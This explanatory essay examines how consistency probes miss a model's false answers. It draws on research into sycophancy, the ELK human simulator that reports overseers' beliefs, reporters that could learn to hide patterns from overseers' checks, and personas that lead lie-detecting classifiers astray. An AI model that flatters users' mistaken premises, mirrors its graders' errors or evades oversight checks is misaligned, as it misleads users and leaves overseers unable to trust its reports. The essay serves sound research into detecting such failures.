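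Taxi routes and orbits may not represent well what language models do with a subject like pharmacology. The models in the taxi study were trained only on routes, with no map and no text from which to learn what a map is. A language model has been trained on many textbooks that contain the half-life formula, and it can write out the calculation before it answers. On probability questions, which also have explicit rules, the best models that Potash tested were already close to fully coherent. Nobody has shown that they are equally coherent about drugs, but a single number and a few formulas are far easier to keep consistent than the streets of New York, and a model that calculates from the formulas will have fewer inconsistencies for probes to find.

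## A model that answers from its user's worldview

The next system learned from its training texts that the drug's half-life is 6 hours, which is correct, and it answers 6 when asked in a new conversation. But when a hospital pharmacist mentions in passing that the half-life is 12 hours and then asks how to space the doses, the system accepts that figure and uses it in every calculation. If the overseers run their consistency probes within the pharmacist's conversation, every answer fits a half-life of 12 hours.

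Sycophancy means agreeing with a user at the expense of truth. Consistency probes would detect its crudest form. If a model repeated "12 hours" to please the pharmacist but calculated concentrations from the 6 hours it had learned, the results would not fit the 12-hour half-life it stated. The pharmacist's system passes because it has adopted both the premise and its consequences.

The pharmacist's system can even be more coherent than the model that learned from misprinted handbooks. That model's texts might still have contained the correct free fraction of 64%, which would have contradicted the half-life it learned. The pharmacist's system also learned 64%, but it can calculate that a half-life of 12 hours requires a free fraction of 32% and give that figure instead.

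### Swapping the user

The overseers' consistency probes vary the question but keep the user fixed, so every answer follows from the same worldview and no two answers conflict. The overseers can see that the answers depend on the user only if they compare the system's answers to the same question from users with different beliefs.

| Question | User believes 12 hours | User believes 6 hours | User believes 3 hours |
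|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 12 h | 6 h | 3 h |
| Level 12 hours after 400 mg | 5 mg/l | 2.5 mg/l | 0.63 mg/l |
| Clearance | 2.3 l/h | 4.6 l/h | 9.2 l/h |
| Free fraction | 32% | 64% | 128% |

A drug's half-life does not depend on who asks about it, so a correct system would give the same answer across each row. Swapping the user is therefore a consistency probe like the others. In the notation of Fluri and colleagues, P is "the same question about the drug, from two different users" and Q is "the two answers are equal". The overseers can apply this probe without knowing the half-life. The system fails it at the first swap, so it passes every probe only in a battery that leaves the swap out.

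The right-hand column also contradicts itself, because a free fraction cannot exceed 100%. Any half-life below about 3.9 hours would require the kidneys to filter more than 7.2 litres an hour. If overseers pose as a user with an extreme enough belief, the system must therefore correct the user, misstate how kidneys work or contradict itself.

Some answers should depend on the user. The right dose for a user depends on their weight, for example, so the overseers have to keep such questions out of the probe. A user's remark can also be evidence. If the pharmacist had measured a half-life of 12 hours in forty patients, a good model would take that measurement seriously. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark for counting every changed answer as sycophancy, even when the change was justified.

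Overseers can test whether a model is deferring to its user or responding to evidence by keeping the information the same and changing only whose belief it is. "I believe the half-life is 12 hours" gives a model little more information about the drug than "a pharmacist believes the half-life is 12 hours". *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) used paired first- and third-person wordings like these to describe people's expertise. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, cite a finding that models agree more with beliefs stated in the first person.

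### Overseers who share a mistake

Now suppose the misprint has misled the pharmacologists instead of the model. Every overseer believes the figure is 12 hours, and so does every user they could recruit, so swapping one user for another doesn't change the system's answers. The overseers could still pose as somebody who believes it is 9 hours. This would expose a system that takes the belief from the conversation, but not one that acquired it in training, when the overseers graded its answers. The second system's answers have the form f(q, u₀), where u₀ stands for the overseers who graded it, and posing as another user does not change u₀.

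In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call a system of this kind a human simulator. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what a series of actions will lead to and predicts what the camera will show. Another, the reporter, answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. The overseers train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in cases they can't follow. For instance, a robber might replace the diamond with a fake that looks the same on camera. To predict the picture correctly, the predictor must have represented the replacement somehow.

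Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator translates what the predictor has worked out about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted picture and reports that. The two give identical answers as long as people can tell what happened, so the training scores don't favour either. But given the fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there.

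Suppose a developer trains a model to predict the pulse, blood pressure and hours of sleep on patients' charts after each dose of the drug. The drug's effects fade quickly, and the model predicts them well by calculating with a quantity that halves every 6 hours. The pharmacologists see the same charts, but they think that the drug's half-life is 12 hours and that the patients have grown used to it. A direct translator would report a half-life of 6 hours, while a human simulator would report 12 and, if asked why the effects fade so soon, would say that the patients have developed tolerance. The human simulator's two answers are consistent with each other and with every chart.

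Mistakes in the grading make the simulator more likely. If the overseers grade 1,000 answers and are wrong about three of them, they will mark 997 of the direct translator's answers correct and all 1,000 of the human simulator's. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside because they are already worried that the two would score equally on perfect data, but they point out that training would favor the simulator if the human ever made a mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an account for general readers, explains that after a single wrong label the only rule that fits all the labels is "tell what the human questioner thinks is the truth".

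One remedy is to get the grades from someone who knows more than the observers. In the vault, a trusted operator would use the controls to try to fool the observers, then record what really happened. Christiano and colleagues imagine a hundred software weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator exploits number 9, and an observer who considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing. A reporter that simulated this observer would contradict the operator's record, and training would correct it. But a reporter that simulated a perfectly thorough observer, who checks all hundred, would match the record every time. It would still fail on an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

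### Would a simulator contradict itself?

A simulator of people might fail consistency probes because people hold contradictory beliefs. The pharmacologists may believe that the half-life is 12 hours, the free fraction is 64% and the filtration rate is 7.2 litres an hour. The earlier clearance calculation showed that these figures are inconsistent, so a system that repeated all three would fail any probe that linked them.

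However, training need not produce a simulator that copies people's lapses. If overseers penalize contradictions, a system scores better by reporting what the overseers would believe after resolving their own. Christiano and colleagues in effect start with a human who has already done this, because they model human reasoning as a Bayes net. This is a network of linked probabilities that defines one joint distribution over all its variables, so its answers obey the rules of probability by construction. The perfectly thorough observer is a reporter that does the best inference it can within this network.

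Tidying up sometimes removes the error, though. The pharmacologists' three beliefs cannot all be true, so at least one has to change. If they are surest of the free fraction, because a laboratory measured it, the half-life changes to 6 hours, which is correct. If they are surest of the half-life, the free fraction drops to 32%, and the simulator is consistent but wrong. The objection therefore has some merit. A tidied-up simulator makes fewer mistakes than the people it simulates, but the mistakes it keeps fit everything else they firmly believe, which makes them the hardest for consistency probes to find.

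Christiano and colleagues also looked for a subtler probe that would detect even a consistent simulator by comparing its answers across many cases. Suppose the vault's system has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond only looks safe. Some plans share a feature that looks harmless, such as repeated access to one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this feature raises the chance of tampering to 49%, but humans still estimate that chance at 1%. When the feature is present, the camera shows a safe diamond about half the time.

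A human simulator has to explain those pictures as a human would. Humans consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the simulator reports each in 25% of cases. It almost never reports both, although independent events with those frequencies would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a successful defence in 1%, and both in 0.5%, as expected for independent events. Overseers could notice that the simulator reports both too rarely without knowing whether any particular diamond was safe.

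A reporter could also learn to hide the pattern. If the overseers penalised it, training would reward whatever can "look consistent according to the checks that a human can apply". Christiano and colleagues sketch a reporter that starts from the human's conclusions and adjusts them until the suspicious correlations disappear. They suspect that some such strategy always exists, since otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth. The two statements about the election candidate led to the same conclusion. It is unclear whether the pretence would take more computation than honesty. If it did, developers could favour the honest reporter by penalising computation. Christiano and colleagues think the pretence could take little computation in some cases, but call their argument "very far from watertight".

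### Sycophancy in real models

Language models show milder forms of the behaviour that Christiano and colleagues described in hypothetical systems. Their training also contains the kind of grading error that would favour a simulator. Developers train assistants partly on people's choices between two responses. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed such choices and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained to predict their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one. All five assistants in the study were sycophantic across four kinds of writing task.

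*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) later traced one form of sycophancy to this stage of development. The study examined 13 saved versions of open models from five lineages, from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, to the released assistant. Base models seldom dropped an answer because the user objected to it, but every version with further training did. When the objection named an alternative, most of these further-trained versions gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones.

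Comparing a model's early and late answers easily catches one that gives way during a conversation, but would miss one that adopts its user's view at once, as the pharmacist's system does. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed 300 five-turn conversations between ten models and simulated users, and had a judge classify the model's position after every turn. Only 31.5% of the conversations ended with the position they had started with. In 26.6%, the model began neutral or refused to take a side and ended by agreeing with the claim under discussion. Of the two conversation formats, the one that produced more sycophancy overall showed less drift towards the user's side, at 36.3% of conversations against 51.0%, because the models conceded the user's arguments in the first turn and had little room left to drift.

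Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, recorded models' positions on a set of questions, had the models debate or read, and then asked the same questions again. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and on whether to answer risky requests, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. GPT-5 changed 72.7% when the other side used information to persuade it and GPT-5 did not have to argue a side of its own. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions after reading long texts, without any debate. In the debates, the other side was another language model, which may argue better or worse than a human user.

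The same experiments tested whether the models acted on their new positions, for instance by asking a model that had come to support veganism to choose a restaurant. Actions often shifted with statements, but by different amounts. In the debates, Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed in 40.0% of cases, far more often than its statements, while GPT-5's changed in 40.6%, less often than its statements. Geng and colleagues conclude that statements and actions are only partly aligned. If so, a probe that compares what a model recommends with what it does could detect some adopted worldviews, because the model has only partly adopted them.

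In everyday use, people often don't state their worldview, so a model has to infer it. Jain and colleagues studied this with 38 American college students, who each sent a chatbot an average of 90 queries over two weeks. The researchers then had models explain political topics with and without a student's conversation history, and the students rated how far each explanation reflected their own views. Such ratings are unusual in the field, and Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticize researchers for measuring sycophancy without asking how people perceive it.

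GPT-4.1 Mini could infer the political views of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 those of 45%. When a model inferred a student's views correctly, its explanations reflected them more strongly than when it did not, by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. This is the closest measurement to the pharmacist's case, because the models changed how they framed a whole topic without being asked to agree with anything. *BeliefShift* (2026) cites related work in which models came to mirror the belief systems of the personas they talked to. However, the effect in Jain and colleagues' study is modest and the sample is small. A framing that a student recognises as close to their own views is also not necessarily false.

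The last point applies to sycophancy in general. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) notes that measuring sycophancy requires ground truth about the user's claim, because agreeing with a correct claim is helpful. Overseers without an answer key can tell that a model's answers depend on the user, but not which users it is misleading. These measurements also don't show how consistent a model's shifted answers are with each other. A model could move towards its user's view on half the questions in a subject and contradict itself on the rest.

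### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

If a model's answer should not depend on the user's opinion, developers can train it to give the same answer with and without that opinion. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) does this with pairs of prompts. The clean prompt contains only a multiple-choice question, and the wrapped prompt adds a remark that the user likes one of the wrong answers. The model answers the clean prompt and is then trained to give the same answer to the wrapped one. Chua and colleagues introduced this method earlier as bias-augmented consistency training.

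Irpan and colleagues added a version that matches the model's activations in place of its words. It minimises the average of

‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

over the model's layers and over the stretch of text with which both prompts end. Here h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model, which stay fixed. A preliminary experiment suggested that this could work. When the researchers copied the clean prompt's activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read the wrapped prompt, it resisted the user's suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Training the model to produce such activations by itself achieved 64%.

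The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally well across four open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without lowering accuracy on the exam questions when no user made a suggestion. On two of the larger models, training on the words raised accuracy slightly. Training on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, generally worked less well. This supports one reason for using the model's own answers, which is that they are never worse than what the model can already do. Another reason is that developers don't have to rewrite a set of example answers when they change their guidelines.

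Training on the model's own answers also means that nobody has to know the correct ones, so the procedure does not check whether its targets are true. This does no harm to the pharmacist's system, which answers 6 hours to the clean prompt. Training would extend that answer to users who believe 12. A model that had learned from the misprinted handbooks would answer 12 hours to the clean prompt, and training would make it give that wrong answer more consistently. If it learned to ignore all users' suggestions, it would resist even a user who correctly suggested 6. A human simulator whose overseers believe 12 hours already gives that answer to both prompts, so training would have no difference to remove. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume good behaviour on the clean prompt, and that training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. In their experiments on harmful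 requests, they kept only the cases where the model had refused the clean version.

### What would expose the dependence

The overseers can test whether a system takes its premise from the conversation by removing the cues about the user and asking again. They have to remove more than the remark about 12 hours, since a model can also infer the user's views from earlier conversations or from a memory profile that the product keeps. Jain and colleagues also had models respond to personal-advice scenarios, with and without context from a student, and used a language model to judge the responses. Adding a student's memory profile increased overly agreeable advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro by 45%, though the newer GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. The answer without cues may also be wrong, because a system that knows nothing about the user may answer for a typical pharmacist, who may believe the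 12-hour figure too.

Comparing two users with different beliefs is cleaner than comparing a user with an empty conversation, because only the belief differs. In the same study, Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after synthetic conversations that had nothing to do with the student. If the researchers had compared a student's own conversation only with an empty one, they would have attributed some of this increase to the student's views.

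A human simulator passes both tests, so the overseers need questions on which they themselves are wrong. The cause of stomach ulcers was once such a question. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stress and excess acid, and then Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium caused many of them. Asking a present-day model about ulcers would not expose a human simulator, because its graders know about the bacterium. The test requires graders who still hold the old belief and a system with enough data to discover the truth. Researchers could create these conditions by giving the graders the misprinted handbook, letting the model learn from the patients' charts, and keeping the blood samples to themselves.

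If the system then reported 6 hours, it would not be simulating those graders, though it might be simulating better-informed ones, like the observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. If it reported 12, it might be a human simulator or it might never have worked out the true figure. The charts help distinguish these two explanations. A system that predicts how quickly the effects fade in new patients, at unfamiliar doses and intervals, has probably worked out something that halves every 6 hours. Christiano and colleagues use a similar criterion, under which a model most likely knows that its answer is wrong if it denies an event but correctly predicts the event's observable consequences.

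Looking inside the system might provide more direct evidence. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposals from a public contest, describes attempts to recognise a human simulator by its resemblance to a model known to predict human behaviour. Work on ordinary sycophancy gives some reason for hope. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three suspected kinds of sycophancy across 948 situations. A classifier given only the models' responses identified the kind 57.8% of the time, but a simple boundary separated the three perfectly in the activations from the 14th layer onward. Those researchers knew which kind each situation belonged to, but overseers who share a false belief have no labelled examples of it, and a classifier trained on their judgements could learn to detect what they believe.

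Outcomes that nobody knows yet avoid this problem, because no grader could have taught the system the answer. Suppose the overseers ask what next week's blood samples will show 12 hours after a dose, and record the system's answer. A human simulator gives the figure they expect, 5 mg per litre, but the laboratory measures 2.5. An outcome that matches the overseers' expectations can't expose a simulator, which would have predicted it too. The overseers can't know in advance which of their expectations are wrong, so they need to test many outcomes, preferably in areas where their forecasts have often been wrong.

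Each outcome can expose a human simulator only once. After the laboratory reports a half-life of 6 hours, the overseers believe that figure, and a human simulator with access to the result will also answer 6. Its answer about this drug is then correct, but it will still repeat the overseers' mistakes about every other drug.

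## A model that answers inside a fiction or a persona

A medical publisher instructs a language model to answer as its most famous author did. His 1968 handbook gives a drug's half-life as 12 hours, because his blood test could not distinguish the drug from a breakdown product that stays in the body longer. He calculated the clearance and the free fraction from that figure. The model learned the correct half-life of 6 hours from modern texts, but it also learned the handbook's contents, and under this instruction it answers 12. It writes in ordinary modern English and mentions neither the author nor 1968.

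Twelve hours is the right answer inside the frame. Someone who asks where Sherlock Holmes lived wants to hear "221B Baker Street", not that he never existed. But the overseers think they are asking about the drug, and the model is answering about the handbook.

Their battery of probes can't reveal this, because the instruction is the same in every conversation and swapping one user for another makes no difference. Changing the role would reveal it, but the overseers don't know there is one.

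### How a language model keeps to a role

A language model can keep up a role because of what it computes, as Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain. The model takes a stretch of text w₁, …, wₙ, called the context, and gives every possible next word (strictly, every word or fragment of a word) a probability

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ).

A program picks one of these words, adds it to the context and runs the model again. A chatbot's context usually begins with text, hidden from the user, that describes the role the chatbot should play. The most likely continuation is then what a person fitting that description would say. The role is usually a helpful assistant, but the same process works for a handbook author from 1968.

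Much of the consistency follows from this process. Once the context contains "the half-life is 12 hours", the model is unlikely to write that only a quarter of the dose remains after 12 hours, because authors seldom contradict themselves within a page. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot commits to no object and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well.

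In the game, resampling could also hint that the model is playing a role if the overseers ask about details missing from the handbook. The model gives a half-life of 12 hours in all twenty new conversations because the handbook states it. But the model would have to invent a name for the author's laboratory assistant, and would probably invent a different one each time. This variation would be weak evidence of a role, because models also invent details when they are not playing a historical character.

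Shanahan and colleagues suggest using behaviour to distinguish kinds of false answer. Resampling exposes a chatbot that makes things up, but not one that plays a truthful character and has wrong information in its weights. A chatbot that plays a deceiver may also pass resampling, but it has to adapt its lies to what each listener knows. In their example, a car dealer's chatbot misleads one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, and someone who plays both buyers in turn can catch it. The handbook author isn't trying to deceive anyone and gives every listener 12 hours, so these tests can't distinguish the publisher's model from one that learned the wrong figure.

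They also claim, more contentiously, that no character is the model's own voice. With a chatbot, they write, "it is role-play all the way down". On this view, 6 hours is only the answer the publisher's model gives when it plays a modern assistant, not what it really believes. They acknowledge that their account mainly describes models trained only to predict text, and that it is unclear how far it holds after further training. Researchers can at least test whether a model's activations still represent the correct answer when its output is wrong.

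### Instructions, conversations and fine-tuning

A frame is easiest to remove when it is set by an instruction that the overseers can see. A frame can also build up over a conversation without anyone intending it. Suppose a novelist asks an assistant for help with a story set in a hospital in 1968 and, thirty messages later, asks how long the drug stays in the blood. The assistant may answer for the hospital in the story. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) linked a model's default assistant persona to a direction in its activations. A model's position along this direction is a weighted sum of its activations. Deliberate prompting could move a model away from the assistant end, and so could some kinds of natural conversation.

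Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, can build a frame into the model itself. In 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on three passes through 208 examples. In each example, the user asks for a species of bird and the assistant replies with a 19th-century name that is no longer used. The fine-tuned model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the 19th century. It called the electrical telegraph a major recent invention and said there were 38 US states, which was correct from 1876 to 1889.

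By 1876 the telegraph was more than thirty years old, so the two answers don't quite belong to the same year. Betley and colleagues note that the persona may be a loose set of behaviours that share only the assumption that it is the 19th century, rather than one coherent character. Consistency probes might therefore find contradictions in such a model, though the experiment did not test this.

Their explanation for the spread from birds to everything else is roughly Bayesian:

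P(persona | examples) ∝ P(examples | persona) × P(persona).

Suppose a modern assistant would give an outdated bird name 1% of the time and a 19th-century speaker 90% of the time. Each example then multiplies the odds in favour of the 19th-century speaker by 90, and ten examples multiply them by about 3 × 10¹⁹. A persona that is 19th-century only when it names birds would fit the examples equally well, so which of the two is more probable depends on P(persona), which reflects the model's earlier training. The training texts contained many 19th-century speakers and presumably none who became one only when asked about birds. Betley and colleagues offer this explanation after the fact, and doubt that it will be easy to find a theory that predicts such effects in advance.

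The publisher could produce a frame in the same way by fine-tuning its model on 200 entries from the 1968 handbook because it likes their terse style. Even if it left out the entry for this drug, the model could still learn to answer as if it were 1968. Someone who searched the 200 entries for a wrong half-life for the drug would find none. Even specialists have trouble predicting such effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning researchers predicted what behaviour various datasets would induce and were right in 63% of trials, against 50% for guessing. The datasets came from a search for examples with hidden effects, so ordinary training data may be easier to judge.

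### Do frames leak?

The publisher's model has modern knowledge that could slip into its answers, unlike a model trained only on texts from 1968 and earlier. Historians who want to simulate the past have studied this problem as anachronism. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, had GPT-4o continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A separate model then estimated when each continuation was written, and its estimates peaked in the 21st century. Giving GPT-4o twenty period examples instead of one did not help. After the researchers fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about two thousand period passages, the estimates for its continuations were almost the same as for the real books.

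Human readers were harder to fool. The researchers chose 250 period passages on topics that people now understand differently, such as beri-beri, which writers then often blamed on a fungus and doctors now attribute to a poor diet. Experts saw each passage next to three model answers and had to pick out the real one.

| Source of the text | How often experts took it for the real one |
|---|---|
| Book from 1905–1914 | 56% |
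| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on period passages | 30% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 4% |

They would have chosen each source 25% of the time by guessing. Some models also included disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that" in up to 20% of their outputs. In the drug example, such a disclaimer would reveal both the role and the correct half-life. A modern style or attitude would not help, because modern phrasing doesn't contradict a half-life of 12 hours. In another part of the study, experts judged whether single answers were plausible for 1914. They often had to do research first, and they agreed only moderately. The overseers in the drug example would need similar knowledge of 1968, and would have to suspect that 1968 was relevant. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and newer models may imitate the past better.

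In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether models playing a role stand by the role's false beliefs and reason from them. They used 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. They inserted a false claim the character would have believed as the model's own statement, for example that light waves travel through an invisible substance called the aether. They then either challenged the claim ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a question whose answer depends on it. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 300 answers in character, stood by the claim in only 14.2% of cases and reasoned from it in 34.5%. A more thorough method, Open Character Training, trains the model on a written description of the character's voice and worldview and then on self-descriptions in character. It raised these figures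 to 62.3% and 70.1%.

Judging from these numbers, consistency probes would probably break many roles. If each follow-up question were an independent trial, a model that reasons from its false claim 34.5% of the time would have about a 0.5% chance (0.345⁵) of passing five in a row. At 70.1%, the chance is 17%. A more deeply trained role is therefore much more likely to survive a battery of probes. The result for challenges is weaker evidence, because a model may withdraw a claim to agree with the user rather than because it has left the role. The researchers also supplied the claims, so the model may have been defending statements it would not have made. The handbook role is also less demanding than Darwin's worldview.

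### Looking for the truth behind the role

If a model answers "12 hours" while playing a role but still represents 6 hours internally, a classifier trained on its activations might find the correct figure. Contrast-consistent search trains such a classifier without labels, by optimising it for consistency. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the method's loss does not favour truth, and they also tested whether the classifier would follow a character's opinion.

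In one experiment, researchers gave the language model Chinchilla a set of film reviews. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert on such reviews whose answers everyone copies, and stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The prompt then asked for the model's own view. Contrast-consistent search and two other methods that use no labels produced classifiers that accurately predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict whether the review was positive. In a model further trained to follow instructions, the effect was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion emphatically. A classifier trained on correct labels did well throughout.

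The researchers point out that these results may have nothing to do with opinions. Each text contained the word "positive" or "negative" once as Alice's view and once as the answer. A classifier that detected only whether the two words matched would have produced the same results.

Another version of the experiment left Alice's opinion implicit. The task was to name the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The final text came without an answer from her, so a classifier could not succeed by matching words. The effect was weaker than when her opinion was explicit. Almost half of the classifiers from contrast-consistent search, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's answer for companies and were accurate on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the correct topic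 even for companies, although the activations still showed separate clusters for Alice's answers.

Farquhar and colleagues also argue that adding more consistency rules would not solve the problem. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. A coherent character's beliefs, such as those of the handbook author in the drug example, satisfy the same rules as true beliefs, so a search for consistent features can find either.

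Labels from a context where the model answers truthfully can help. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name Bob appeared. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 23 + 45 = 78. They trained 96 of these "quirky" models, eight on each of 12 tasks. They then trained classifiers on the activations from Alice's prompts and applied them to those from Bob's.

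They measured the share of the gap between truthful and untruthful behaviour that a classifier closed:

recovered share = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a true statement above a false one. The ceiling is the score of a classifier trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. The floor is the score of one trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder test, the classifiers were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The best one scored 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, recovering about three quarters of the gap. A separate detector learned what activations normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from this pattern. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score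 of 0.95, without having seen any of Bob's errors.

Classifiers on the models' middle layers mostly matched the truth, while those on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers. The researchers also had prompts on which they knew the model would answer truthfully. The drug's overseers have only prompts like Bob's, because the publisher's model plays its role in every conversation.

### When the direction for truth turns around

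The classifiers in the quirky models learned from the same kind of question that they later judged. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained theirs on general facts and applied it to whatever topic a conversation had reached. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3, in its version with 27 billion parameters. They gave it yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, followed by either answer, and trained a classifier to separate the activations for correct answers from those for incorrect ones. They summarised the result in a margin,

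margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, incorrect answer)],

where φ is the classifier's score and the sum runs over the questions. A positive margin means that the correct answers score higher overall, and a negative margin means that the direction has turned around.

When the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers, the margin turned negative. The classifier might have learned which answer the situation called for instead of which answer was true, so the researchers trained a new one on opposite-day examples as well, which required it to identify correct answers in both settings.

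They then replayed two longer conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In both, the new classifier's margin turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic, but stayed roughly the same for general facts. The model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

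| Share of correct answers | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Philosophers could dispute which answers about consciousness are correct, so the researchers added the chakras conversation, partly because its answers are less ambiguous. The result was similar when the model wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the direction flipped depending on which copy the model was playing.

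Explicit fiction had a much smaller effect. The margin hardly moved after a science-fiction story, requested by the user, about a civilisation inside the sun. It moved somewhat more after a story about a language model with Gemma's name that becomes conscious, but still much less than in the conversations. This is a problem for the drug's overseers, because the handbook role resembles the conversations more than the stories. The model's answers contain nothing that marks them as fiction. But the evidence comes from only a few conversations and stories.

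Lampinen and colleagues interpret their results as role play, not as a change in what the model believes. Experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues also suggest that a model can play a role with little change in its beliefs. They scaled a classifier so that false statements scored 0 on average and true ones 1. Fine-tuning Llama on a character's answers raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, and Open Character Training raised it by 0.12. However, falsehoods that a character would have believed ended up scoring higher than falsehoods on the same topics that he would have rejected.

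The two studies could both be right if many classifiers don't measure truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models. The models gave the correct answer as an ordinary assistant and a false one in one of 15 roles, such as a medieval physician or a flat-earther. The study then tested eight earlier classifiers meant to detect falsehoods. Many failed, particularly when the correct and the false answers followed the same role description. Otherwise, a classifier could succeed by recognising the role description alone.

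Further tests showed that some classifiers were tracking something other than truth. In one, the model had to calculate 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers compared the correct answer in round brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in square brackets, "[11]". A classifier that prefers "[11]" is tracking whether the answer follows the instruction rather than whether it is true. Two other tests separated truth from what the model was likely to output and from what its character privately believed. Every earlier classifier failed at least one of the three tests. A new classifier, trained on elementary facts that included answers in conflict with an instruction, passed all three and did best overall in the role-play tests.

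On this evidence, a direction that reverses during a conversation may have tracked what the role required all along. Training on opposite day removes one such confusion but not necessarily the others. The distinction hardly matters to the drug's overseers, because the classifier would accept 12 hours either way.

### Breaking the frame

Overseers can check a system on facts they already know. This would catch the model with the bird names, which counts 38 states, but it can miss a frame that covers only one topic. After the chakras conversation, Gemma still got 95% of the general facts right while getting every chakra question wrong. Facts close to the suspect answer make a better test. The overseers could ask for the half-lives of five other drugs that laboratories have remeasured since 1968. If the system gives the old values for all five, it is probably taking its figures from an old source.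 The test won't reveal this if the handbook was right about those drugs or left them out.

Asking the system what year it is, or who it is, takes even less effort. These questions can reveal a character with a period and a name, but many frames have neither. After the consciousness conversation, Gemma's accuracy fell by 50 percentage points on questions about consciousness but by only about three on questions about its identity. If the publisher's instruction asked only for the author's figures, its system could still correctly answer that it is an AI model and that the year is 2026. An outdated answer also doesn't prove that a model is playing a role. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model that names France as football world champions because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022. They would call this playing a person from 2018, but no instruction or conversation put the model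 in that role, and removing the context would not change its answer.

Starting a new conversation removes whatever the old one built up. What else the overseers have to remove depends on where the frame came from:

| How the overseers ask | Frame from an instruction | Frame from a conversation | Frame from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation, same instruction | 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
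| New conversation, no instruction | 12 → 6 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Model from before the fine-tuning, no instruction | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |

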